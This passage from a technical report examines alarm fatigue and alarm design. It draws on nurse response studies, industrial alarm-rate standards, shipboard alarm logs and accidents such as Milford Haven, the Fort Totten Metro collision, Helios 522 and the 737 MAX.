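| No family member at the bedside | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

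Response times also rose by about 15 percent with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer predicted how quickly nurses responded, although that link had been the main finding in 2015.

Bonafide said the nurses did "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, but a commentary in the journal called the response times "astonishing". The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of under a minute for actionable alarms, which supports Bonafide's view.

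That figure calls for some caution because alarms that got a fast response were more likely to be labeled actionable. An alarm could get that label because a nurse arrived and did something. The researchers reduced this problem by including alarms that nobody witnessed but that should have led to action. The sample of 50 alarms is also too small to show how often a nurse would be late for a real emergency.

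### What "fatigue" means

A nurse's slow response to an alarm could have at least four causes. She may be desensitised, so that alarms no longer catch her attention, whatever they mean. She may notice the alarm and reasonably judge that it is probably unimportant. She may be busy with another patient, or she may not hear the alarm.

If desensitisation were the main cause, heavy recent exposure should slow the response to every alarm, including serious ones. The 2017 study found no effect of recent exposure, and staff responded quickly to life-threatening rhythms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found only a small effect across three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. Taken at face value, the paper's estimates imply that an extra 120 alarms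 an hour would add about one second to the high-severity time and 25 seconds to the low-severity time. But confirming an alarm may mean only pressing a button, so these times don't show how soon anyone examined the patient.

The Philadelphia results fit reasonable discounting better. Nurses responded faster when the type of alarm or the patient's recent history made a real problem more likely, and more slowly when a parent was there who could call for help. Experienced nurses were slower than new ones, perhaps because they had learned how rarely the alarms mattered. The nurses' behavior resembles the probability matching seen in the laboratory, except that nurses have other information about which alarms to answer. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, based on direct observation of nine nurses and 207 responses, also found that nurses relied on clinical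 context.

The effect of parents' presence may not apply everywhere. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017), nurses in a Dutch newborn unit with private rooms said they respond faster when parents are present. This is the nurses' own account, and they may have good reason to hurry when a frightened parent is beside a premature baby.

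Workload clearly matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of discounting. Nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast, but hospitals usually assign one nurse to one patient because that patient is very ill. In the 2015 study, each ward patient produced roughly 14 alarms an hour about their condition. A nurse with four such patients would hear one about every minute and could do little else if she answered them all. The researchers sought out patients with many alarms, so a typical shift would be quieter.

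Failure to hear the alarm is the least studied explanation for delayed responses. In Philadelphia, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, so closed doors that muffle the sound cannot account for all the delay. In the 2015 study, the message contained only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse could read it, decide that the cause was probably another loose sensor, and still be recorded on video as not responding.

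Response time includes the time a nurse takes to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem and act. Recording when she opens the message, as well as when she reaches the bedside, would separate noticing from the rest. Staged alarms would also help, because researchers would know the correct response in advance. Luo, McLoone and colleagues developed a way to time responses to simulated emergencies on working wards without the expense of video analysis.

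Questionnaires are cheaper, but they measure how nurses feel about alarms rather than how they respond to them. A nurse can find alarms exhausting and still answer them promptly, or ignore them without feeling tired. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

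Rest or training might help a nurse whose attention has faded, but a nurse who has correctly learned that 99 alarms in 100 need no action will change her behaviour only if the alarms become more informative or she has more time to check them.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospital staff can set alarm limits for each patient but often leave the defaults in place. In a later analysis of heart-rate alarms in the San Francisco units, nurses adjusted the limits for only 51 percent of the patients who had such alarms. The first change came after a median of 18 hours, typically raised the upper limit by five beats a minute, and did not reduce the number of alarms. In a randomised trial that Bonafide's group published in 2018, staff on some wards used their safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell among the patients they discussed, but not across the wards as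 a whole.

Changing the default alarm settings for all patients has more effect. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues at Boston Medical Center reported that weekly audible alarms on a heart ward fell from 87,823 to 9,967 after the ward widened its heart-rate limits and made the remaining alarms sound until a nurse dealt with them. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell by half, but a trial on one ward over a few weeks includes too few arrests to show that the new settings caused the drop.

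Short delays also remove many alarms. Görges and colleagues calculated in 2009 that a 14-second delay would eliminate half of the intensive-care alarms that staff had ignored or that had led to nothing useful, and a 19-second delay would eliminate two-thirds. Drew and colleagues cite another analysis, which estimated that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would cut alarms by 70 percent. Both results came from applying delays to previously recorded data, so neither shows whether nurses would have responded faster or patients would have done better.

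The evidence conflicts on how much electrodes contribute to alarms. Cvach and colleagues reported in 2013 that alarms fell by 46 percent on two wards after nurses began changing electrodes daily. But Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9 percent of false rhythm alarms. Fresh electrodes may prevent many technical alarms but few of the rhythm alarms that worry nurses most.

Training has had a modest effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a before-and-after test in which intensive-care nurses received a manual on alarms. The share of alarms they checked and dealt with properly rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent, still less than half.

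The best evidence of a benefit to patients comes from a project that added alarms. In 2010 Taenzer and colleagues described an orthopaedic ward at Dartmouth where continuous oxygen monitors paged the nurse. To avoid unnecessary pages, the ward set the limit at 80 percent, below the usual 90, and added a delay. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. Similar wards without the system did not improve in the same way. But most patients on the ward had no continuous monitoring before the project, so the benefit may have come from the monitoring rather than the alarm settings. A fair test of the settings would give two groups the same monitors with different limits.

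### Emergencies that a quieter monitor could miss

A wider limit or longer delay turns some annunciated problems into unannunciated ones. In the San Francisco data, a 30-second delay before reporting ventricular tachycardia would have eliminated 93 percent of the true alarms. The other 7 percent were cardiac arrests, and each would have gone unreported for 30 seconds, which Drew and colleagues considered too long. A 10-second delay would still have eliminated 85 percent of the true alarms.

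Hospitals that widen their alarm limits often report no missed emergencies, but this is weak evidence because emergencies are rare. If a ward has 20 emergencies during a trial and the monitor detects them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Trials in premature babies give another reason to be careful about lowering oxygen alarm limits, although they tested oxygen targets and not alarm limits. Five trials with about 5,000 babies compared a target of 85 to 89 percent oxygen saturation with one of 91 to 95 percent. About 20 percent of the babies in the lower group died, compared with 17 percent in the higher group. A few percentage points of saturation can therefore matter if nurses come to treat a lower alarm limit as a safe level.

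Machine-learning filters pose the same problem less visibly. Suppose a filter on the San Francisco monitors had removed 80 percent of the false rhythm alarms and 2 percent of the true ones. The share of alarms that were true would have risen from 11 to 38 percent, which should make nurses more willing to respond. But the filter would also have suppressed 28 true alarms in a month. A 2015 competition to design such filters penalized suppressing a true alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one through. That penalty seems far too low when the suppressed alarm is for a stopped heart. For the deadliest rhythms, it would be safer to leave the alarm on and use the filter's result only to change its priority, or to make the software check all seven leads first.

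### The US accreditation requirement

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits hospitals in the United States, made alarm safety one of its National Patient Safety Goals in 2014, under the code NPSG.06.01.01. On 1 January 2026 it replaced these with its *National Performance Goals* (2025), which cover alarms under the code NPG.01.05.01. According to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), the change introduced no new requirements.

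A hospital must first identify its most important alarms, based on what staff say, its own incident records, published guidance, the risk to patients if an alarm fails or nobody attends to it, and whether the alarm is needed or only adds to the noise. It must then have written policies for these alarms that cover suitable settings, when staff may change or disable an alarm, and who has the authority to do so. The policies must also cover how staff respond to each alarm and how they check that it is set correctly, works properly and can be detected.

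The last of these checks addresses alarms that nobody can hear. The goal sets no maximum response time and, unlike guidance for process plants, no maximum number of alarms. A hospital could meet the goal with well-written policies and still not know how long its nurses take to reach a patient.

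## Alarm floods and routine alarms in control rooms

In a refinery or a ship's engine room, hundreds of sensors monitor machines that share power and cooling water, so one fault can set off many alarms at once. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The cruise ship Viking Sky had one when it lost power off Norway in 2019. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) quotes the accident report's figure of about 1,000 alarms in the first ten seconds.

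### How one fault sets off so many alarms

Suppose a pump supplies the tank, and the factory uses the water to cool ten machines. The pump stops. The control room soon gets alarms for the stopped pump, low pressure in the supply pipe, low inflow and low tank level. After 20 minutes the tank is empty. Each machine then raises an alarm for low cooling flow, another for high temperature and a third when it shuts down. Only the first of these 34 alarms identifies the cause, and by then it may have scrolled off the screen.

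Another 30 alarms are nuisance alarms caused by limits that suit only normal running. A stopped machine has no speed, oil pressure or power consumption, so all three readings fall below their low limits.

Some alarms also repeat, which engineers call chattering. If one machine's temperature hovers around its limit and crosses it every ten seconds, its alarm goes off 60 times in ten minutes, bringing the total caused by the stopped pump to 124.

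The flood can also hide a dangerous failure. If one of the ten machines fails to shut down, it raises fewer alarms than the others, and the operator has to notice which alarms are missing from a long list.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter fuels. It exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

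Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated and reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that a control valve was shut although the control system indicated that it was open. The indication was misleading, like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island. Pumps kept sending liquid into a vessel that could not drain. The liquid escaped through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and overfilled a drum there. An outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which caught fire. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and caused about £48 million of damage.

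HSE's investigators found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds for each operator if they shared the work equally. If each alarm took 30 seconds to read and act on, together they could have dealt with 44 of the 275.

The count doesn't show that the flood caused the explosion. HSE also criticised a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, displays that gave no overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running. By the last 11 minutes, the operators had been struggling for hours. A display comparing the flow of liquid into and out of the vessel would probably have helped them more than a shorter alarm list at the end, because they could have used it to discover the shut valve much earlier.

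### The industrial limits and the evidence behind them

Three documents set the usual limits. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. The current fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out in November 2024. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that it adds material on remote sites. The other two documents are the American standard ISA-18.2 (2016) and the international standard IEC 62682 (2014, second edition 2022). EEMUA describes both as aligned with its guide.

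The two standards recommend these targets for each operator:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 150 alarms a day, and 300 at most |
| Busiest ten minutes | 10 alarms or fewer |
| Time in flood | Less than 1 percent |
| Ten most frequent alarms | No more than 5 percent of the total |
| Priorities | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium, 5 percent high |

An alarm flood, as usually defined, starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the number falls below 5. EEMUA's guide treats more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as clearly excessive. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

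These limits are based more on experience and committee judgement than on experiments. The main research behind the original guide was an HSE survey in the late 1990s, which covered 96 operators at 15 sites. ISA-18.2 describes its targets as approximate and dependent on the process, the displays and the operator's skill.

A simple workload calculation gives some idea of what the limits assume:

share of time spent on alarms = alarms per minute × minutes per alarm

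If each alarm takes one minute to handle, ten alarms in ten minutes occupy the operator completely. At 300 a day, or about two every ten minutes, alarms take up a fifth of the operator's time. But if each alarm means sending a colleague to a valve and waiting five minutes for an answer, two every ten minutes leave no time for anything else. The maximum average rate is manageable only if most alarms need a quick response.

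The priority target doesn't solve floods either. If 5 percent of the alarms at Milford Haven had been high priority, the operators would still have received a high-priority alarm about every 47 seconds. Counting by fixed ten-minute periods can also hide a short flood. Nine alarms at the end of one period and nine at the start of the next would meet the limit, even if all 18 came within a minute.

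Units that meet the limits can still have upsets. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe a comparison of two pairs of similar process units at one site over three months. Engineers had reviewed every alarm on the newer units but few or none on the older ones. The newer units averaged about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. The older ones had rates up to seven times higher, and two to three times as many bursts of more than 10 alarms in ten minutes. Yet the newer units had an unplanned shutdown, while the older ones ran steadily. The comparison suggests that reviewing alarms reduces their number, but four units are too few to show any effect on safety.

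### Alarm rates on ships

The shipping industry's code on alerts has no numerical limits of this kind. Schliemann-Haug works for Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships. He and his colleagues applied the IEC 62682 limits to engine-room alarm logs from 11 ships. None of the ships met the limit for the busiest ten minutes or the limit for the ten most frequent alarms.

| Type of ship | Number | Most alarms in ten minutes | Share from the ten most frequent alarms |
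|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise ships | 3 | 2,401 to 4,691 | 12 to 64% |
| Passenger and vehicle ferries | 4 | 54 to 408 | 27 to 90% |
| Tankers | 2 | 21 to 79 | 33 to 36% |
| Vehicle cargo ship | 1 | 282 | 17% |
| Offshore supply ship | 1 | 52 | 36% |

The highest rate was nearly eight alarms a second. Three cruise ships averaged between about 1,850 and 2,500 alarms a day, at least six times the maximum in the standards, and one of them had about 22,500 in a single day. Two of the ferries met the limit for average alarm rate.

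The choice of benchmark affects how bad the results look. According to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, fewer than half the ships met the benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour. A ship with 29 an hour would meet it but still have 696 a day, more than twice the 300-a-day maximum in the process standards.

The Maritime Executive's article on the research, *LR incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026), refers to 40 million alarm events over 2,000 operational days. Even if every ship had averaged 2,600 alarms a day, the total would be 5.2 million. Most of the 40 million events must therefore be something other than new alarms, perhaps alarms clearing or crew members silencing them.

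Crews seem to stop registering many of the alarms they hear. Engineers on one large cruise ship estimated that they got 22 alarms an hour, but the logged average was 105, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). On another voyage, observers counted 163 alarms on the bridge in under three hours as a ship passed through the Strait of Gibraltar, while the officers guessed there had been 50 to 70.

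Schliemann-Haug and colleagues also gave questionnaires to 65 officers on 15 ships. The officers said that 29 percent of their ten most frequent alarms required them to do something, compared with 26 percent in HSE's survey of process operators. Thirty-eight percent of the engineers said that in a major upset they always had to accept alarms without time to read them. On one ship, two engineers had to stop other work to acknowledge alarms, mainly to end the noise so that they could think. On another, the spa pool sometimes set off so many alarms that the crew took turns muting them.

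Some ships have engine rooms designed to run unattended so that engineers can sleep. On five such ships, alarms interrupted about 63 percent of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The share of nights with an alarm ranged from 30 percent on the best ship to 94 percent on the worst. An engineer on the worst ship might therefore be short of sleep when the next alarm flood begins.

The researchers deliberately chose ships from companies with good safety performance, so other ships may do worse. They also had no logs from container ships or bulk carriers, and three cruise ships can't represent the whole cruise industry, even though different yards built them almost a decade apart.

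### Fort Totten

Frequent alarms can also hide a rare failure when they don't arrive in a flood. This happened on the Washington Metro in 2009, when a safety system failed silently and control centre staff were used to thousands of minor alarms a week.

The Metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats a section with no signal as occupied. A broken wire also cuts off the signal and stops any train behind. The circuit is fail-safe, like the one that would have revealed the dead flap alarm at Detroit.

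The train detection system's design did not protect against a false signal. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), electronic modules near Fort Totten station produced an unwanted oscillation that resembled the real signal. A 738-foot section of track could therefore register as vacant even with a train on it.

On 22 June 2009, shortly before 5 p.m., train 214 entered that section behind another train. A six-car train is about 450 feet long, so all of it could fit in the faulty section. The system lost track of train 214 and stopped sending it speed commands, so it came to a halt. Its operator assumed that he was too close to the train ahead and waited for the commands to return. This was a reasonable assumption, because that was usually why the commands stopped.

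Train 112 was following under automatic control. Its commanded speed dropped to zero at 4:56:41, and 39 seconds later it went back up to 55 miles per hour. The collision cut electrical power to the tracks 48 seconds after that. The operator of train 112 had pressed the emergency brake. She and eight other people died, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

The control centre's software had an alarm for this kind of failure, called "failed vacant", which it raised when a train seemed to vanish from a section in the middle of its journey. It raised about 3,000 of these a week, along with 5,000 "failed occupied" alarms for sections that registered a train when none was there. Together, they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 faulty circuits, out of 3,000, caused most of them.

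Under the software's rules, the loss of train 214 should have set off at least one failed-vacant alarm. It would have looked like the other 3,000 that week, and the computer deleted any minor alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. Even a controller who recognised it would have had less than a minute to radio train 112 or cut the power.

The Metro had classed both alarms as minor because they were so frequent, even though a circuit that wrongly registers an empty track removes the protection against a collision, while one that wrongly registers a train delays the service. The NTSB concluded that managers had given train control system faults a low priority, and that this probably influenced how controllers, technicians and train operators responded to them.

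The Metro had also had a warning in 2005, when another circuit failed to detect stopped trains near Rosslyn station and the train operators narrowly avoided two collisions. Engineers developed a better test afterwards, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed in 2009 knew about it. Crews had worked on the Fort Totten circuit five days before the crash, and the test would have revealed the fault.

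Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged the Metro to analyse track data continuously and raise an automatic alert whenever the system stopped detecting a train (METRO Magazine, 2009). The alert would prompt staff or equipment to stop or slow trains. But if it had simply replaced the existing failed-vacant alarm, it would have stopped trains somewhere on the network about every three and a half minutes. The Metro would first have to repair the 100 worst circuits or find a way to distinguish an undetected train from a flickering circuit.

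### Reviewing an alarm

Process plants try to avoid such mistakes through rationalisation, a review in which engineers and operators justify each alarm or remove it. For the tank's high-level alarm at 90 percent, a review might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What could cause it? | The inlet valve sticks open |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The tank overflows and production stops |
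| What should the operator do? | Send a colleague to close a hand valve |
| How long does that take? | 6 minutes |
| How much time is available? | 5 minutes |

The available time is the remaining space divided by the rate of filling. There is 1 cubic metre of space above the 90 percent mark, and water enters 0.2 cubic metres a minute faster than it leaves:

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 minutes

The alarm gives the operator 5 minutes to prevent an overflow, but the response takes 6, so the alarm is useless for this fault even if it works perfectly and the operator answers at once. Moving the alarm to 80 percent gives the operator 10 minutes, 4 more than needed. The alarm's priority then depends on how serious the consequence is and how little time there is to respond. A water overflow might deserve medium priority, while an acid overflow would deserve high priority.

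The alarm can't cover every cause of an overflow. If the level sensor jams, only a second sensor will help, whatever the limit.

An alarm that sounds when the inlet valve is fully open usually means that the factory needs more water and the operator has nothing to do, but the controller may instead be masking a leak. A reviewer might delete the alarm because it rarely requires action, which would leave such a leak unannunciated until the level started to fall. It would be better to replace the alarm with the plausibility check that uses flow meters.

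The same review would have separated the Metro's two alarms, giving the failed-occupied alarm low priority and the failed-vacant alarm the highest. Because there would be perhaps 48 seconds to prevent a collision after a failed-vacant alarm, the reviewers would have good reason to make the system stop the trains automatically.

### Deadbands, delays and repairs

Suppose the tank's alarm is now set at 80 percent and sloshing pushes the reading back and forth across that limit. A deadband stops the repeated alarms by requiring the level to fall well below the limit, say to 75 percent, before the alarm can clear and sound again. A delay, like those on hospital monitors, filters out brief crossings. ISA-18.2 suggests a 5 percent deadband and a 60-second delay as starting points for level readings. For this tank, the delay would use one of the 4 spare minutes.

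Both settings can hide a fault that makes a reading chatter. A member of Schliemann-Haug's team spent seven days on a cruise ship working through its ten most frequent alarms with the crew. Two of the alarms came from the steam system, where someone had mounted two valves incorrectly, so their controllers were pushing the temperature the wrong way. A wider deadband would have quietened these alarms without fixing the valves. Other alarms had simpler remedies, such as topping up a tank.

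The crew dealt with six of the ten alarm sources that week, and the owner later fixed the rest. The six had produced 101,925 alarms in six months, about 21 percent of the total, and the other four had produced 121,600, or about 27 percent. Professional Mariner reported that the project cut alarms by almost half over six months. That overstates the evidence, because the percentages describe alarms that occurred before the repairs. The total would fall by half only if no new source replaced these ten, and the most frequent alarm in this ship's latest list had not been among the top ten in 2023. On a second cruise ship, Lloyd's Register found that a 32 percent reduction was achievable in the first week.

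### Shelving and suppression

An operator who is waiting for a repair may want to hide a repeating alarm. Shelving does this for a limited time, such as half an hour, and keeps the alarm on a list so that the next shift can see it. When the time runs out, the alarm returns.

Ship crews often silence alarms in a riskier way. On some ships, an alarm that an officer silences without acknowledging stays inactive and doesn't sound again when the problem recurs. During one cruise ship's departure, the log recorded 106 alarms, but observers noticed only 42, of which the watchkeeper silenced 34 as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. Lloyd's Register attributes the difference partly to alarms that sounded at the same time and partly to earlier silencing. Nobody had set a time for the alarms silenced earlier to return. Professional Mariner reports that crews sometimes physically bypass alarm circuits,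 which is even harder for the next watch to discover.

Software can also suppress alarms according to the state of the plant. In the example with the ten machines, hiding the speed, oil pressure and power alarms for each stopped machine would remove 30 alarms from the flood. But if the software registers a machine as stopped while it is still turning, it will hide the low oil pressure alarm even though the bearings still need oil.

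The Metro's software had a suppression rule with the same weakness. Flickering circuits created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train from the screen whose track signals had disappeared for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. The rule could not distinguish a ghost from a real train that the system had lost, so it also removed the train that a controller most needed to see.

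A safer rule would use two independent signs that a machine has stopped, such as its speed and the current in its motor. The software could also check that the expected changes occur. If a shutdown should bring the oil pressure to zero within a minute, the software could raise an alarm only for a machine whose pressure stays up. The operator would then see which machine failed to stop, without getting 30 useless alarms.

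### Recognising the cause of a flood

Another approach is to keep every alarm and use software to find what started the flood. The same fault tends to set off similar alarms each time, so the software can compare a new flood with old ones whose causes engineers have identified.

In 2013 Cheng, Izadi and Chen adapted an algorithm that biologists use to match DNA sequences. It lines up two lists of alarms, adds points for matches and subtracts points for gaps or mismatches. It also allows changes in order when alarms arrive close together, because a few seconds' difference may mean little. For example, "pump stopped, low pressure, low inflow" and "low pressure, pump stopped, low inflow" would count as nearly the same sequence if the first two alarms arrived close together.

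Machine-learning classifiers can be trained on labelled floods for the same task. Examples are scarce because a well-run plant may go months without a serious upset, and its equipment may change in the meantime. Engineers can generate floods in a simulator, but the results then depend on whether the simulator includes faults found in real plants, such as chattering sensors and wrongly mounted valves.

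A new kind of fault is even harder to classify. A classifier whose only labels are "pump stopped", "power lost" and "valve stuck" has to give the fault one of those labels, as the car software did with the mattress. It also needs an "unknown" label, because a wrong label may send the operator to the wrong machine during the few minutes when the right action would still help.

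## What an alarm must convey to produce the right action

An operator who notices an alarm may still do the wrong thing because the alarm sounds like another one, doesn't indicate the cause, or stops before the danger has passed. The alarm's design and the time the operator has to respond both affect how often this happens.

### Audibility and the choice of sense

An alarm has to be louder than the noise around it, but one that is too loud startles people and drowns out speech. In 1982 the psychologist Roy Patterson advised Britain's Civil Aviation Authority to set cockpit alarms 15 to 25 decibels above the level at which a pilot could just hear them over the background noise.

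Alarms can also drown one another out. Momtahan, Hétu and Tansley (1993) recorded 49 alarms in the operating rooms and intensive care unit of a Canadian teaching hospital and calculated that several could mask others nearby. Surgical saws and drills could mask many of the operating-room alarms.

Busy people can miss even a clearly audible alarm. Dehais and colleagues (2014) had 28 private pilots make two landings in a simulator, with an alarm sounding on each. All 28 noticed it on the calm landing. On the landing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, 11 (39 percent) did not report the alarm or respond properly. A louder alarm might not have helped, since the same sound had been loud enough on the calm landing. Few pilots missed the alarm in the windshear if they had already flown the calm landing, so familiarity may have helped.

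As a precaution, an alarm can alert the operator through a second sense. The US rule on cockpit alerts, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires this for both warnings and cautions. The aircraft maker Cessna objected that some cautions did not need a second sense. The FAA kept the requirement because the crew must be aware of a caution immediately, as with a warning, even though they can act on it later. Many airliners also have a stick shaker, which rattles the control column when the wings are close to stalling (losing lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle).

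### Matching the sound to the urgency

People judge a sound's urgency partly by its speed and pitch. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) varied one property of a warning at a time, asked listeners to rate its urgency and fitted the ratings with

perceived urgency = *k* × (amount of the property)^*m*

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *m* was about 1.35 for the speed of the pulses, 0.50 for the number of repetitions and 0.38 for pitch. To double the perceived urgency, a designer must multiply the property by 2^(1/*m*). That means making the pulses 1.7 times as fast, repeating them four times as often or raising the pitch about sixfold. Speed is therefore the most practical choice. If the tank held acid, its overflow alarm could pulse much faster than an alarm for low water pressure.

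These are ratings by people sitting and listening, so they show how urgent a sound seems and not whether anyone responds correctly.

The US rule on alert colours requires red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions, and allows any colour except red or green for advisories. Airbus wanted to keep red flags on some displays for failures that need an immediate response only in certain phases of flight. The FAA refused because pilots would have to work out which meaning applied each time. The FAA also limits other uses of red and amber so that pilots do not get used to seeing them when nothing is wrong.

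### One horn with two meanings: Helios 522

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca with its cabin pressurisation set to manual instead of automatic. Greece's accident investigators, the AAIASB, found that the pilots had missed the setting in three separate checks (*Aircraft Accident Report, Helios Airways Flight HCY522*, 2006). A light showed that the system was in manual, but the light was green, which pilots associate with normal operation.

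As the aeroplane climbed, the air in the cabin thinned, and at 12,040 feet a horn sounded. The pilots should have put on oxygen masks and stopped the climb. Instead they briefly disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and pulled back the throttles, then reconnected both systems and kept climbing. The airline's dispatcher said the captain had radioed to report a take-off configuration warning.

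That warning used the same horn. On the ground, the horn meant the flaps or another control were in the wrong position for take-off, and in the air it meant the cabin pressure was too low. The take-off warning works only on the ground, so in theory the sound was unambiguous, but most pilots hear the horn only on the ground, where pulling back the throttles is the right response. The AAIASB considered whether the captain, who was German, had simply used the wrong English name, but his actions suggested that he had confused the two warnings.

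Later alerts drew the crew's attention further from the cause. The thin air set off a warning about equipment cooling, and the passengers' oxygen masks dropped, which lit another lamp. Both events used the same master caution light. The first to occur turned it on, and because nobody cancelled it for 53 seconds, the second did not trigger it again. The button that silenced the horn was beside the pressurisation controls, where someone worried about a take-off warning had no reason to look, so the horn kept sounding while the captain discussed cooling fans with an engineer on the ground. When the engineer asked whether the pressurisation was set to automatic, the captain asked where to find the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment. Lack of oxygen may already have been affecting his judgement.

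The last radio transmission came 7 minutes and 43 seconds after the horn started. The autopilot flew the aircraft on to Athens, where it circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died.

Regulators first tried to fix the problem with procedures. The FAA's *AD 2006-13-13* (2006) noted other incidents involving 737s and required pilots to memorise parts of the emergency procedure. *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, reported that several more crews had failed to recognise the horn, including one that first took it for a mobile phone. The FAA then addressed the design by requiring separate warning lights, on older 737s in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737-100, -200, -200C, -300, -400* (2011) and on newer ones in *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company* (2013).

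The FAA's *SAIB 2025-08* (2025) warns of a wiring error that affects the cabin altitude warning lights on some 737s equipped for high-altitude airports. When the crew select the high-altitude mode, the lights come on at the usual cabin altitude of 10,000 feet instead of the higher limit.

Giving every fault its own sound would not be practical either, because people can learn only a limited number. In the Canadian hospital, operating-room staff could identify an average of 10 to 15 of their 26 alarms, depending on their job, and intensive-care nurses 9 to 14 of their 23. Intensive-care staff were not reliably better at recognising the important ones. FAA guidance compiled by the U.S. Department of Transportation therefore recommends one tone for all ordinary warnings and another for all cautions, with the details on a screen. EASA's guidance, published alongside *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and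 visibility*, accepts a sound with several meanings if a light, message or vibration identifies the condition.

### Naming the fault or the action

The FAA guidance in the US Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013) divides a message into the system, the location and the problem. For the tank, that might be "LEVEL – SENSOR A – STUCK". The message should also lead the crew to the right checklist. In the 1968 autopilot experiment, a panel that identified the failed part helped pilots far more than a general caution light did.

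When only seconds remain, an alarm should name the action to take. A pilot about to hit a mountain hears "pull up", not a description of the terrain. EASA recommends that such warnings have their own voice message or tone, and their own visual alert directly in front of each pilot.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two kinds of display with 27 airline pilots flying a simulator in icing conditions. One showed where ice had formed, and the other gave instructions for recovering. Both helped when they were correct. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and wrong instructions did the most harm. Unlike a named fault, which a pilot can compare with other evidence, an instruction gives the pilot no reason to check it.

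For the tank, the instruction "close the hand valve" would be right if the inlet valve had stuck open but wrong if a faulty sensor were reading too high. With several minutes to respond, the operator is better off seeing the name of the fault and the readings that indicate it.

### Several alerts and no named cause: the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor greatly overstated the angle at which the wings met the air. An automatic function called MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

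According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker on the captain's side of the Lion Air aeroplane for most of the flight. It corrupted the captain's speed and altitude readings too, and the resulting disagreement between the two pilots' instruments triggered further alerts. None of these alerts identified the sensor or indicated that MCAS was moving the tail. Boeing had intended an "AOA DISAGREE" (angle of attack) message to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aeroplanes with an optional display.

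The crew needed a single message identifying the failure that caused all these alerts. Ranking the alerts by urgency would not have helped, because the most urgent one, the stall warning, was false. EASA's guidance suggests combining alerts that follow from one failure into a higher-level alert, but the system has to recognise the common cause first.

A September 2019 NTSB report examined the assumptions behind the 737 MAX's certification. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" rather than in a more severe category because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement. It tested this in a simulator by moving the horizontal stabiliser without failing the sensor, so the test pilots had only one clear symptom to respond to. The crews who crashed also faced the other alerts caused by the failed sensor and had to work out which symptoms mattered.

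The assumed response time was about four seconds, similar to the one Beringer and Harris had questioned two decades earlier. A US House of Representatives report later revealed that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic.

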